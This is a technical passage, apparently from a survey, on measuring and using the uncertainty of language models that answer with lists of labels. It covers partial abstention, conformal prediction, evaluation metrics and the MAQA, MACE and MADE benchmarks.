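Inclusion frequencies also need checking against held-out questions before they can serve as probabilities. If only 60% of the labels that appear in 10 of 12 lists are correct on those questions, such labels should stay open at c = 0.2, even though the rule would include them based on their frequency of 0.83. Small samples also cause errors. A label that the model includes 70% of the time should stay open, but it has a 25% chance of appearing in at least 10 of 12 lists, and the rule would then include it.

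Missing a label and adding a wrong one can carry different penalties. In *Multilabel Classification with Partial Abstention*, Nguyen and Hüllermeier (2021) extend the rule to any loss that is a sum over labels. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong diagnosis code, 4 for a missing code and 0.2 for a code left open. The system should still include a code at a frequency of 0.8 or more, but it should exclude one only at 0.05 or less. With 12 samples, it should exclude only codes that appear in none of them.

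The penalty for open labels also need not grow in proportion to their number. If a pharmacist has to look at the answer anyway, checking a second drug takes less time than checking the first. Nguyen and Hüllermeier model this with a penalty of a × K × c / (K + a) for a open labels out of K. With four labels and c = 0.7, the penalty is 0.56 for opening one label and 1.4 for opening all four. In pattern 1, guessing C has an expected loss of 0.5, so guessing is better. In pattern 2, guessing all four labels has an expected loss of 2, so leaving them all open is better, although each label is as doubtful as C was. The system can find the best choice by ranking the labels from least to most doubtful and trying every cut-off.

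The 2020 experiments used six datasets with 6 to 174 labels. Partial abstention often had a much lower total loss than either deciding every label or abstaining on all of them, as the theory predicts when the probabilities are reasonably accurate. But the probabilities came from logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, so the experiments don't show whether inclusion frequencies from a language model are accurate enough.

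### When mistakes do not add up label by label

Under F1 loss, the penalty for a mistake depends on the rest of the list. In pattern 1, guessing C has an expected F1 loss of 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 penalty for leaving C open. The system therefore guesses, although with the same c it left C open under Hamming distance. A user who switches to F1 has to choose c again, because a wrong label no longer adds 1 to the loss.

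The most uncertain label may not be the best one to leave open. Suppose three labels are independent, with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and the system may leave exactly one open. If it includes the first two and leaves the third open, the expected F1 on the decided labels is 0.733. If it leaves the second open instead, its highest possible expected F1 is 0.72. It should therefore leave open the label with probability 0.3, even though the one with probability 0.5 is more uncertain.

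Nguyen and Hüllermeier prove that, for independent labels, the best answer under F1 includes the most probable labels, excludes the least probable and abstains on the block ranked in between. The block need not be centred on a probability of one half, and any of the three groups can be empty. The system can try every possible block and keep the best one. In the 2021 paper, they extend this result to Jaccard similarity and several other measures.

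Assuming that labels are independent can make a system abstain when answering would be better. Suppose the penalty is 1 if any decision is wrong, however many labels are wrong, plus 0.2 for each label left open. In pattern 2, a system that treats the labels as independent would calculate that any full list has only a 1 in 16 chance of being right, which gives an expected penalty of 0.94. It would therefore leave all four labels open, for a penalty of 0.8. But {A, B} makes up half of the samples, so returning it has an expected penalty of only 0.5.

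For pattern 2, the most useful reply may be "either A and B, or C and D", which a system cannot express by marking each label separately. Nguyen and Hüllermeier mention such answers but don't pursue them, because there are too many possible sets to list. A system that samples lists would only have to choose among the few sets that appear in its samples.

### What an empty set means

The Bayes-optimal answer under Hamming distance follows a majority rule, which returns the empty set if no label appears in at least half of the samples. Tomov and colleagues treat an empty set as abstaining. In their example, a model is asked which oceans border the USA, and the samples are {Pacific}, {Atlantic} and {Indian}.

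But the empty set can also mean that none of the labels apply. If the model answers "none" in all 12 samples, the majority rule returns the empty set, just as it does in the oceans example, where no sample was empty. If a program stores only the set, these two cases are indistinguishable, and a user could take a refusal as a statement that no ocean borders the USA.

The rule chooses the empty set for the oceans because it penalizes an omission less than a wrong guess. The empty set differs from each sample by one label, whereas {Pacific} differs from each of the other two samples by two, for an average of 1.33 across all three. The empty set is two labels away from the paper's reference answer, {Pacific, Atlantic}, while {Pacific} and {Atlantic} are each one label away.

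The majority rule can also hide uncertainty even when the list it returns isn't empty. If A appears in every sample and B in 45% of them, the rule returns {A} without showing that B was nearly included.

In an example from Nguyen and Hüllermeier, three rules give different results on the same samples. Suppose four of 16 samples are empty, three are {A, B, C}, and {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} appear three times each. The most common answer is the empty set. The majority rule returns {A, B, C}, because each label appears in nine of the 16 samples. Partial abstention with c = 0.2 leaves all three labels undecided.

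The safest solution is to record abstention separately from the set, marking each label as included, excluded or open. The oceans would then all be open at c = 0.2, because their frequency of 0.33 is above the cut-off for exclusion. But excluding every label does not always justify reporting "none apply". If 20 labels each appear in 15% of the samples, the rule excludes all of them, although the average sample contains three labels. A system should therefore also check how many samples are empty before it reports that none apply.

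### A guarantee for each label

The rules so far depend on how well the scores match reality. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, even if the scores are poorly calibrated. Örnbratt (*Applying Conformal Prediction for LLM Multi-Label Text Classification*, 2025) used it on 159,571 Wikipedia comments with six toxicity labels, such as insult and threat. About 90% of the comments had none of these labels. Örnbratt gave them a seventh label, "non-toxic", so that an empty set could no longer mean "none apply".

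The model was BERT, a language model that Örnbratt trained to give a separate probability for each label. It did not generate lists. The procedure for one label, such as insult, has four steps:

1. Set aside calibration comments that the model did not see in training, and select those that really are insults.
2. Give each one the score 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for "insult". A high score means the model nearly missed the insult.
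3. Choose an error level ε, such as 0.05.
4. For a new comment, calculate the same score and compare it with the calibration scores. Include "insult" unless the new score is unusually high.

To make the last step exact, let n be the number of calibration scores and r the number that are at least as high as the new one. The label goes into the set if

(r + 1) / (n + 1) > ε

With 99 calibration comments and ε = 0.05, the set includes "insult" if at least five of them have a score as high as the new comment's.

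At least 95% of real insults are guaranteed to have "insult" in their set, on average over repeated draws of the data. This guarantee requires the new comments to be exchangeable with the calibration comments, meaning their order carries no information. Örnbratt warns that language and labelling standards change over time, which breaks this condition and makes recalibration necessary.

The guarantee limits missed labels but not false ones. A system that put all seven labels in every set would satisfy it. To limit false labels too, one could calibrate a second threshold on comments that are not insults. If a new comment fits both the insults and the non-insults, the system leaves that label undecided, as in partial abstention.

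Örnbratt trained one model on 60% of the data with 15% for calibration, and another on 20% with 60% for calibration. In both, the share of comments whose true labels were all in the predicted set stayed close to the target. At the 1% error level, the model with more training data produced sets about 0.2 labels smaller on average. Its sets matched the true labels best at an error level of about 5%.

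These results look better than they would on a more balanced dataset. The two models got the whole label set right for 92% and 91% of comments at the end of training, but a system that always answered "non-toxic" would have been right for about 90%. The coverage figure also mostly reflects comments with a single label.

Rare labels are a problem because the guarantee holds only on average across calibration sets, and a small set can be unrepresentative. To be 95% confident in the error rate for one particular calibration set, Örnbratt adds a margin of √(ln 20 / 2n). For "non-toxic", with 21,515 calibration comments, the margin is 0.8 percentage points. For "threat", with only 62, it is 15.5 points, so an error level of 5% becomes 20.5%. The larger calibration set has 289 threats, for which the same formula gives 7.2 points. The thesis reports 15.5 points for both sets, probably by mistake.

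Örnbratt considers empty sets a practical strength because a system can send those comments to a person. Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry (2025), in *Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach*, also present empty sets as a way to abstain. But empty sets appeared only when the permitted error reached 5%, and became common at 20%. This is because every comment has at least one of the seven labels, so an empty set always misses something and uses up part of the permitted error. A cautious user who sets a low error level gets larger sets instead. Sets that contain both "non-toxic" and a toxicity label also signal doubt, because the two labels contradict each other.

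In principle, the same procedure works for sampled lists, with inclusion frequency in place of BERT's probability. It would then expose some of the errors that measuring agreement misses. Suppose that in 10% of the calibration cases where C is right, none of the 12 lists contains it. Those cases have the highest possible score, 1. To include C in 95% of the cases where it is right, the threshold must therefore be 1, which puts C in every set. This result is useless as an answer, but it shows that the samples can't support the requested guarantee.

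### From single labels to the whole set

Guarantees for individual labels imply a much weaker guarantee for the whole set. If each of six labels has an error rate of up to 5%, and the errors never fall on the same question, up to 6 × 5% = 30% of answers contain an error, so the whole set is guaranteed to be correct only 70% of the time. If the errors were independent, the guarantee would be 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

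The limit is less severe in Örnbratt's version, where only a comment's true labels can count as missed. The comments have 1.11 labels on average, so at most about 5.6% of them can have a missing label at the 5% level. For toxic comments, which average 2.12 labels, the limit is 10.6%. This explains why coverage for all comments could stay close to the target while the guarantee is weaker for comments with several labels.

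One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the labels. Najjar, Berthou and Vorobieva (2025) describe this approach in *Scaling multi-label conformal prediction with label interactions* and note that it doesn't suit large numbers of labels. A 95% guarantee over all six labels allows each label an error rate of only 0.83%. With 62 calibration examples, the fraction in the inclusion rule cannot fall below 1/63, or 1.6%, so "threat" would go into every set. The rule needs at least 119 examples per label before it can exclude anything, or 999 with 50 labels.

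The alternative is to treat each possible label set as one candidate and score how badly it fits the model's probabilities. The scores of the true sets in the calibration data determine a threshold. With 99 calibration questions and a 5% error level, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these scores. For a new question, the system returns every candidate set that scores no higher than the threshold. On average, the true set is among them at least 95% of the time.

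In pattern 1, we can score a candidate set by writing its labels as ones and zeros and adding up their differences from the inclusion frequencies. {A, B} and {A, B, C} both score 0.5, and every other set scores at least 1.5, so a threshold of 1 returns only these two. The system can then report A and B, which are in both sets, and rule out D, which is in neither. It leaves C undecided because only one set includes it. If the true set is one of the two, A and B must be right and D must be wrong. The whole partial answer therefore has the 95% guarantee, without dividing the allowed error among labels.

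In pattern 2, all 16 possible sets score 2, so a threshold of 1 admits none of them and a threshold of 2 admits them all. Najjar and colleagues use a score that adds a penalty for pairs of labels that never appeared together in the training data. If A and B never appeared with C or D, the penalty leaves seven candidates at a threshold of 2, including {A, B} and {C, D} but not {A, C}.

To avoid checking every possible set, Najjar and colleagues arrange the sets in a tree that starts from the empty set and adds labels from most to least probable. At each point, they calculate a lower bound on the scores of all sets further along the branch, and they skip the branch if that bound is above the threshold. The search still finds every set that belongs in the result, as the guarantee requires. Tyagi and Guo (2023) propose another tree-based method in *Multi-label Classification under Uncertainty*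 and test it in a simulation and on two real datasets.

These guarantees hold on average over all questions, which can bring back the bias of a single threshold. A system could include the true set 99% of the time for questions with one right label and 80% of the time for those with six, and still reach 95% overall if six-label questions are rare. The true number of labels is unknown, but grouping questions by the average length of their sampled lists and calibrating each group separately could reduce this gap.

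Open-ended lists are also difficult because they have no fixed vocabulary of labels from which to build the candidates. A system could use only the sets in its samples, but if the correct set is missing from the samples for 30% of the calibration questions, no threshold can raise coverage above about 70%. To guarantee higher coverage, the system would need a candidate that stands for "some other list", and returning that candidate would amount to abstaining.

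## Testing whether a score works

Whether an uncertainty score works depends on what a user wants it to predict. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes the usual test, which measures how well the score predicts whether an answer is correct, often with AUROC. But a list of labels can be correct in several senses. The table shows how four answers do when the correct set is {A, B, C}.

| Answer | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 | Hamming distance | Missed labels | Wrong labels |
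|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {A, B} | No | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {A, B, C, D} | No | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {A, D} | No | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Two other targets don't fit in this table. A system that releases labels one at a time needs to predict whether each label is right. A researcher may want to predict how far the model's distribution of answers is from the true distribution, which is a property of all the samples rather than of any single answer.

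The same confidence score can look perfect or useless depending on what counts as a correct answer. Suppose a system gives {A, B} with confidence 0.9 when the right set is {A, B, C}. It answers a second question exactly right with confidence 0.7, and a third entirely wrong with confidence 0.5. If an answer counts as correct when it contains no wrong labels, the first two are correct and AUROC is 1. If only exact matches count, the first answer is wrong despite having the highest confidence, and AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

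### Three ways to measure the ranking

AUROC needs a yes-or-no target, so using it with a graded measure such as F1 requires a cut-off. Suppose four answers have F1 values of 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and an uncertainty score ranks them from most to least uncertain as 0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 1.0. The ranking's only error is that it places the 0.8 answer as more uncertain than the 0.4 answer. With a cut-off of 0.5, AUROC is 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.3 or 0.9 it is 1, because the two misordered answers then fall on the same side of the cut-off.

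The concordance statistic avoids the cut-off by comparing all pairs of answers that differ in quality:

concordance = (pairs in the right order + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs that differ in quality

Here five of the six pairs are in the right order, so concordance is 0.83. It counts every misordered pair equally, whether the F1 values differ by 0.01 or by 0.9.

The prediction–rejection ratio takes the size of the difference into account. It measures how the average quality of the remaining answers changes as the system rejects the most uncertain ones:

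| Answers rejected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1, perfect ranking | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Average F1, this score | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Average F1, random rejection | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The ratio is the score's total gain over random rejection divided by the perfect ranking's total gain. For this score it is 0.63 / 0.83 = 0.76. Some tests stop after rejecting half of the answers, which would lower this score's ratio to 0.54. Ratios from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same rejection limit and the same measure of quality.

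Like AUROC, the other two statistics depend only on the order of the scores, so an abstention threshold still needs a separate check on held-out questions.

### Full lists in the original MAQA study

Yongjin Yang, Haneul Yoo and Hwaran Lee, who published *MAQA* in its final form in 2025, tested how well scores predict the quality of full lists. Their dataset has 2,042 questions in three groups:

- **World knowledge (642 questions).** GPT-4-turbo rewrote 592 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, so that each clearly asks for several answers. The team wrote 50 more with over ten answers each, such as one about the members of the Commonwealth.
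- **Mathematics (400 questions).** These ask for all the numbers that meet some condition.
- **Commonsense reasoning (1,000 questions).** Each presents 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions and asks which ones have the answer "yes".

The team told the model that the question had multiple answers and asked for a numbered or comma-separated list. For mathematics and commonsense questions, they also asked it to reason step by step first. A listed item counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer, so an unusual spelling of a right answer could count as an error.

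Three of the five methods use the probabilities for the first token of each listed answer: the highest probability, the gap between the two highest, and the entropy. The entropy is over that single token, not semantic entropy over sampled answers. The fourth method asks the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The fifth, response consistency, is the average similarity between all pairs of five sampled lists. The table gives average AUROC in percent, with single-answer questions from other datasets for comparison.

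| Method | Knowledge, one answer | Knowledge, several | Mathematics, one answer | Mathematics, several | Commonsense, one answer | Commonsense, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 68.6 | 62.7 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 53.8 | 50.1 |
| Gap between top two | 67.7 | 61.8 | 63.2 | 60.7 | 53.9 | 50.0 |
| Token entropy | 74.9 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 54.1 |
| Stated confidence | 65.2 | 61.9 | 63.8 | 63.6 | 58.3 | 52.8 |
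| Response consistency | 81.0 | 78.8 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 64.5 | 65.8 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that entropy and consistency remain effective when several answers are right. Their results support this for consistency, but for entropy mainly on world knowledge questions. On commonsense questions with several answers, entropy is only four points above chance.

The team attributes entropy's success on world knowledge to models concentrating probability on a few candidates at a time, however many answers are right. Each additional right answer lowered the highest token probability by about 0.01 but hardly changed the sum of the five highest. On reasoning questions, token probabilities were high from the start, above 0.9 for some models, and rose further after the first answer. Step-by-step reasoning also raised them, which leaves little variation for a score to use.

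The two kinds of method were also tested differently. The token-based methods score each listed answer, so their AUROC measures whether right answers rank above wrong ones and leaves out right answers the model never listed. Stated confidence and consistency score the whole list. The team counted a list as correct if its precision was above 0.5, because requiring perfect precision left too few correct lists. The ten-point lead of consistency over entropy on world knowledge therefore compares scores from two different tests.

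An example from the 2024 preprint of *MAQA* shows how lenient this standard is. A girl is nine years old, her father is x times as old, and the model has to find every x that puts his age between 30 and 60. The correct whole numbers are 4, 5 and 6. Llama-3-8B answered {4, 5} twice and {3, 4, 5}, {4, 5, 6} and {4, 5, 6, 7} once each. All five lists pass the cut-off, but only one is exactly right, and three leave out 6.

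The preprint reports a consistency of 0.79 for these samples, although only one of the ten pairs of lists is identical. The similarity measure must therefore give credit for partial overlap, which makes it closer to mean pairwise Jaccard distance than to exact matching of whole sets. The measure's strong results are evidence for comparing sets by overlap, at least when the target is as lenient as this one.

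A second example, about the Ivy League universities, is harder for any score based on agreement. Four of the five lists contain "Cornerstone" where Cornell should be. Consistency is high, at 0.83. Every list again counts as correct because the other seven names are right, so the test rewards the score for high confidence in lists that contain a repeated error.

The choice of target changed the results for Llama-3-8B. On the 592 rewritten questions, the AUROC of consistency was 88.5 for precision, 84.5 for recall and 88.9 for F1. Entropy scored 73.0, 66.0 and 70.4. Both were worse at predicting missed answers than wrong ones. On the 50 questions with long lists, consistency instead predicted recall (90.1) better than precision (80.8). But with so few questions, an AUROC of 80 has a margin of error of at least 12 points, so this reversal may be due to chance.

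It is also unclear whether consistency does better or worse when several answers are right. In the preprint, its average AUROC on world knowledge was 79.5 for single-answer questions and 84.7 for multi-answer questions. In the published version, the averages were 81.0 and 78.8. Almost all of the drop from 84.7 to 78.8 comes from one model, Qwen1.5-7B, whose multi-answer AUROC fell from 88.9 to 62.1. The other four models average 83.0 on multi-answer questions in the published version, slightly above their single-answer average of 80.8. Neither version isolates the effect of having several answers, because the single-answer questions differ in other ways. In the commonsense task, for example, the single-answer version is one yes-or-no question.

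### Why the near-random results on MAQA∗ do not contradict this

Tomov and colleagues found that semantic entropy was barely better than chance on the name-one questions of MAQA∗. But they tested it against the model's distance from an estimated true distribution, and a model can be far from that distribution even if it always answers correctly.

Adding a third model to the earlier example with four equally likely drugs shows how much this can matter.

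| Model's answers | Entropy | Chance of a wrong answer | Distance from the true distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right label 97% of the time, the other three 1% each | 0.24 bits | 0 | 2.99 bits |
| Each right label 25% of the time | 2 bits | 0 | 0 bits |
| Each right label 12.5% of the time, one wrong label 50% | 2 bits | 0.5 | 1 bit |

If the target is the chance of a wrong answer, entropy has a concordance of 0.75. It ranks the third model above the first, as it should, and ties the third with the second. If the target is distance from the true distribution, the same entropy values have a concordance of 0.17. The first model has the lowest entropy but is the farthest of the three from the true distribution.

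The two studies differ in more than their target, since *MAQA* asks for full lists and measures entropy within one reply. The moderate results on MACE, which asks for one answer but marks it right or wrong, suggest that the change of target explains a large part of the gap. Exactly how large is unclear, because the models and questions also differed between datasets. A direct test would evaluate the same score against both targets on one set of samples.

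The near-random results matter mainly if the samples are meant to show how common each answer is, as in a survey of what people take for a headache.

### A test on medical-device reports

The tests so far use trivia, puzzles and short factual questions. In *MADE*, Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to medical coding. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports of problems with medical devices, and its staff label each one with codes for what went wrong with the device and what happened to the patient. The dataset has 488,273 reports and 1,154 codes, averaging 8.79 codes per report. The evaluation used 10,288 reports from July 2024 to June 2025.

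The codes form a three-level hierarchy, and choosing a specific code also requires choosing the two broader codes above it. A wrong answer can therefore get a lot of partial credit. If a model picks the wrong specific code within the right subgroup, its set and the correct set have two codes in common out of four distinct codes, a Jaccard similarity of 0.5.

The team tested more than 20 models in four ways. Discriminative fine-tuning trains a model to output a probability for every code. Generative fine-tuning trains it to write the codes as text. The other two ways prompt a model with the code list and ten similar labelled reports. One uses ordinary instruction-tuned models, and the other uses "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. The table shows median results, with the prediction–rejection ratio based on Jaccard similarity.

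| Approach | Jaccard similarity | Prediction–rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative fine-tuning | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Generative fine-tuning | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Prompting, instruction-tuned models | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Prompting, thinking models | 0.47 | 0.21 |

For the three approaches that generate text, these ratios come from token probabilities. Each model's value is for whichever of five token-based scores worked best, which is slightly optimistic because a user would have to choose a score in advance. The prompted instruction-tuned models ranged from 0.20 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.60 for Llama-3.1-70B, and the thinking models ranged from 0.05 to 0.34.

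Agarwal and colleagues compared these scores with a score based on repeated sampling on only two models. They drew five sets per report at temperature 1, calculated the Jaccard similarity of each pair, and estimated the number of different answers from the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix. On the four test patterns used earlier, this score would be 1.2 for one doubtful label, 2 for two rival sets, 2.57 for every possible pair and 1 for the same omission every time. These values equal 1 / (1 − D), where D is the mean pairwise Jaccard distance, so the experiment is close to a practical test of that distance.

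| Score | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, one reply | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Consistency, five replies | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Entropy multiplied by consistency | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Stated confidence | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Comparing sampled sets by overlap worked well on a task with over a thousand possible labels. Without access to token probabilities, a user can compare five samples instead and lose only about 0.03. Sampling adds little for a user who has those probabilities, and it takes about five times the compute. More than five samples might improve consistency, but the paper doesn't test this.

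Rejecting answers by the models' stated confidence worked no better than rejecting them at random. The models had to give their codes and their confidence in the same reply, and Agarwal and colleagues note that asking for confidence in a separate prompt might work better.

The poor result for thinking models may not apply to scores that compare sampled answers. By the time such a model writes its list, its reasoning may have determined which codes to include, so the token probabilities would be high whether or not the reasoning was sound. Each new sample includes new reasoning, which can lead to a different list. The mathematics results in *MAQA* fit this explanation, because token entropy had an AUROC of about 61 after step-by-step reasoning, while consistency had an AUROC of about 91. But that test used older models, and Agarwal and colleagues didn't measure consistency for any thinking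 model.

They also describe all the models as markedly underconfident. They measure underconfidence as 1 minus the average probability that a model gives a code on reports where the code is right. If a language model leaves a code out of its list, they set that probability to zero. A model that missed each code on 40% of the reports where it applied would score at least 0.4, even if it were certain of the codes it listed. For generated lists, the measure therefore mixes low confidence with missed codes. A model could also reduce it to zero by assigning every code to every report with full confidence.

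Missed labels are a more basic problem for the token-based scores, because a language model gives probabilities only for what it writes. A discriminative model gives a probability for each of the 1,154 codes, so it can flag an omitted code as doubtful. According to the team, asking the language model about all the other codes would take too much computation. Sampling several lists partly helps, because a code missing from one may appear in another.

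The FDA's labels are an imperfect standard. Each report appears to have had a single annotator, nobody has measured how often annotators would agree, and some labels originally come from manufacturers. Some apparent model errors may therefore be annotator errors. The test reports may also have been in the training data of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 or Kimi K2, for which the team found no official training cut-off dates.

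### What a benchmark needs

In the appendix on MACE, Wang and colleagues say that a benchmark for questions with several right answers needs three properties. Its answer keys must contain all the right answers and no wrong ones. It must include questions with at least two right answers. It must also control the number of right answers so that researchers can measure its effect.

The MACE paper argues that earlier datasets each lack at least one of three properties: questions with several correct answers, complete answer keys, and a controlled number of answers. TriviaQA and Natural Questions focus on single answers. WebQuestions takes its answers from an incomplete database. SATA-BENCH has complete keys, but its number of correct options isn't controlled. The paper's comparison leaves out MAQA, which is meant to have complete keys but doesn't control the number of answers either. MACE has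 all three properties, but each question asks for only one answer. Since its keys are meant to be complete, a tester could adapt the same facts to test full lists by changing "Name one person who received" to "Name every person who received".

Omitting a single correct label from the answer key can distort the results. Suppose a model includes three correct labels with frequencies of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with frequencies of 0.5 and 0.3. The AUROC is 1. If the key lacks the label with frequency 0.95, that label counts as a confident error and the AUROC falls to 0.67. The distortion is worst when the missing label is well known, because a good model includes such labels most often.

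Two annotators independently checked MACE's answer keys in each domain, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The team then reviewed random samples of 50 entries per domain until a full round found no errors, which took two rounds. An error-free sample of 50 is reassuring, but it is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6% in that domain.

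### A test procedure for sampled lists

Anyone testing a score on their own task should choose the target first, because it determines how to mark the answers. If a pharmacist will check every list, the number of wrong and missed labels matters. If a program will act on the list without review, exact match is the safer target. Marking the same samples against a second target takes little extra work and shows how much the result depends on the choice of target.

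Next, two people should independently complete the answer keys and then check every label that the model gives but the key lacks, since some of these will be right. This check should cover all the models being compared. Otherwise, the key will be biased towards the models whose labels were checked.

The results should appear separately for each number of correct answers, and then for the whole mixture. A score that works within each group but fails on the mixture has the bias that Wang and colleagues found. Separate thresholds for each group might correct that bias, but they won't help a score that fails within a group. A useful graph from Goloburda and colleagues plots the distribution of a score separately for correct answers to single-answer questions, correct answers to multi-answer questions, and incorrect answers. The more the scores of correct answers to multi-answer questions overlap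 with those of incorrect answers, the more correct answers a threshold will withhold.

The tester needs to count missed and wrong labels separately, because a score can detect one kind of error and not the other. For wrong labels, the tester can calculate AUROC over the labels in the returned lists. Some missed labels appear in at least one sample but not in the final list, and a label-wise score can flag these. Others appear in no sample, so even a good score cannot identify them from the samples. The tester can report these as a share of all correct labels.

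The last part of the test uses planted cases of stable but incomplete sets. For scores calculated only from the sampled sets, the tester can create these cases by deleting one right label from every sample. In pattern 1, where half the samples contain C, deleting C lowers the summed binary entropy from 1 bit to 0. If C is right, the score now indicates more certainty even though the samples are worse. This result is predictable without an experiment, but including such cases in the test makes the problem visible even when the score does well on average.

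Tests of follow-up questions and probes need answers in which the model itself omitted a label, because deleting a label from the text doesn't change what the model has learned. The tester can collect questions on which all the samples agree, then use the answer keys to separate complete lists from incomplete ones. Any score that depends only on disagreement between samples has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on this subset, since all its values are tied. A method that asks the model about further candidates should do better. The test needs the complete lists as controls, because without them a method that always reports a missing label would look perfect.

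Margins of error should be calculated using the question, rather than the label, as the unit. Labels from the same list are not independent, so a hundred labels from ten questions give much less evidence than a hundred labels from a hundred questions.

### When the sources disagree

A question can also seem to have several answers because sources conflict. *MAQA* gives an example from AmbigQA, "Which religion has the highest population in Africa?", where the reference answers differ because the sources used different methods and years. The prompt asked for several answers, but Llama-3-8B gave the same one twice, as "Christians" and a misspelled "Christianity".

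Conflicting answers, unlike the labels in a list, cannot all be right in the same sense. If one source reports Christianity as the largest religion and another reports Islam, the set {Christianity, Islam} is wrong as a list of the largest religions, but it is a reasonable summary of the sources if the reply includes the source for each answer. If a model's samples alternate between the two, we can't tell from them whether it has learned both claims or is guessing.

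Conflicts can also concern a single label in a list. Suppose one medical guideline recommends A and B, and another recommends A, B and C. In Pattern 1, half the samples then match the first guideline and half match the second. The doubt about C is justified, but a key based on the first guideline would count C as a wrong label in half the samples, and a key based on the second would count it as a missed label in the other half.

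Both main benchmarks were designed to avoid questions whose answers are disputed or change over time. For *MAQA*, GPT-4-turbo was instructed to reject questions with conflicting or time-dependent answers when rewriting them. For the other benchmark, Wang and colleagues excluded subjects whose answers depend on opinion or change often. Results on these benchmarks therefore don't show how the scores behave when sources disagree. A benchmark could test this by including disputed questions, recording the source and date of each answer in the key, reporting results for those questions separately, and marking whether each reply presents the disagreement correctly.

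### Which models researchers have tested

The published tests cover older models than the ones people use now. *MAQA* covers Llama 3, Qwen1.5, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and MACE covers models from 2024. The tests of Bayes risk go up to Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Agarwal and colleagues included several models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They measured GPT-5's accuracy in labeling reports but not its uncertainty, because it doesn't provide the token probabilities that most of their scores need. Goloburda and colleagues plotted uncertainty scores for GPT-5, but on questions that ask for one answer.

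None of the results from *MAQA*, MACE or *MADE* come from a model released in 2026, and the trends in older models don't clearly predict how newer ones will behave. Wider knowledge can make disagreement a worse sign of error on questions that ask for any one correct answer, but on questions that ask for all of them, it should make the lists more complete and more alike. Models that reason before answering are a further uncertainty. The evidence against using their token probabilities is fairly strong, but the evidence for sampling their lists comes mostly from models that are at least two years old.
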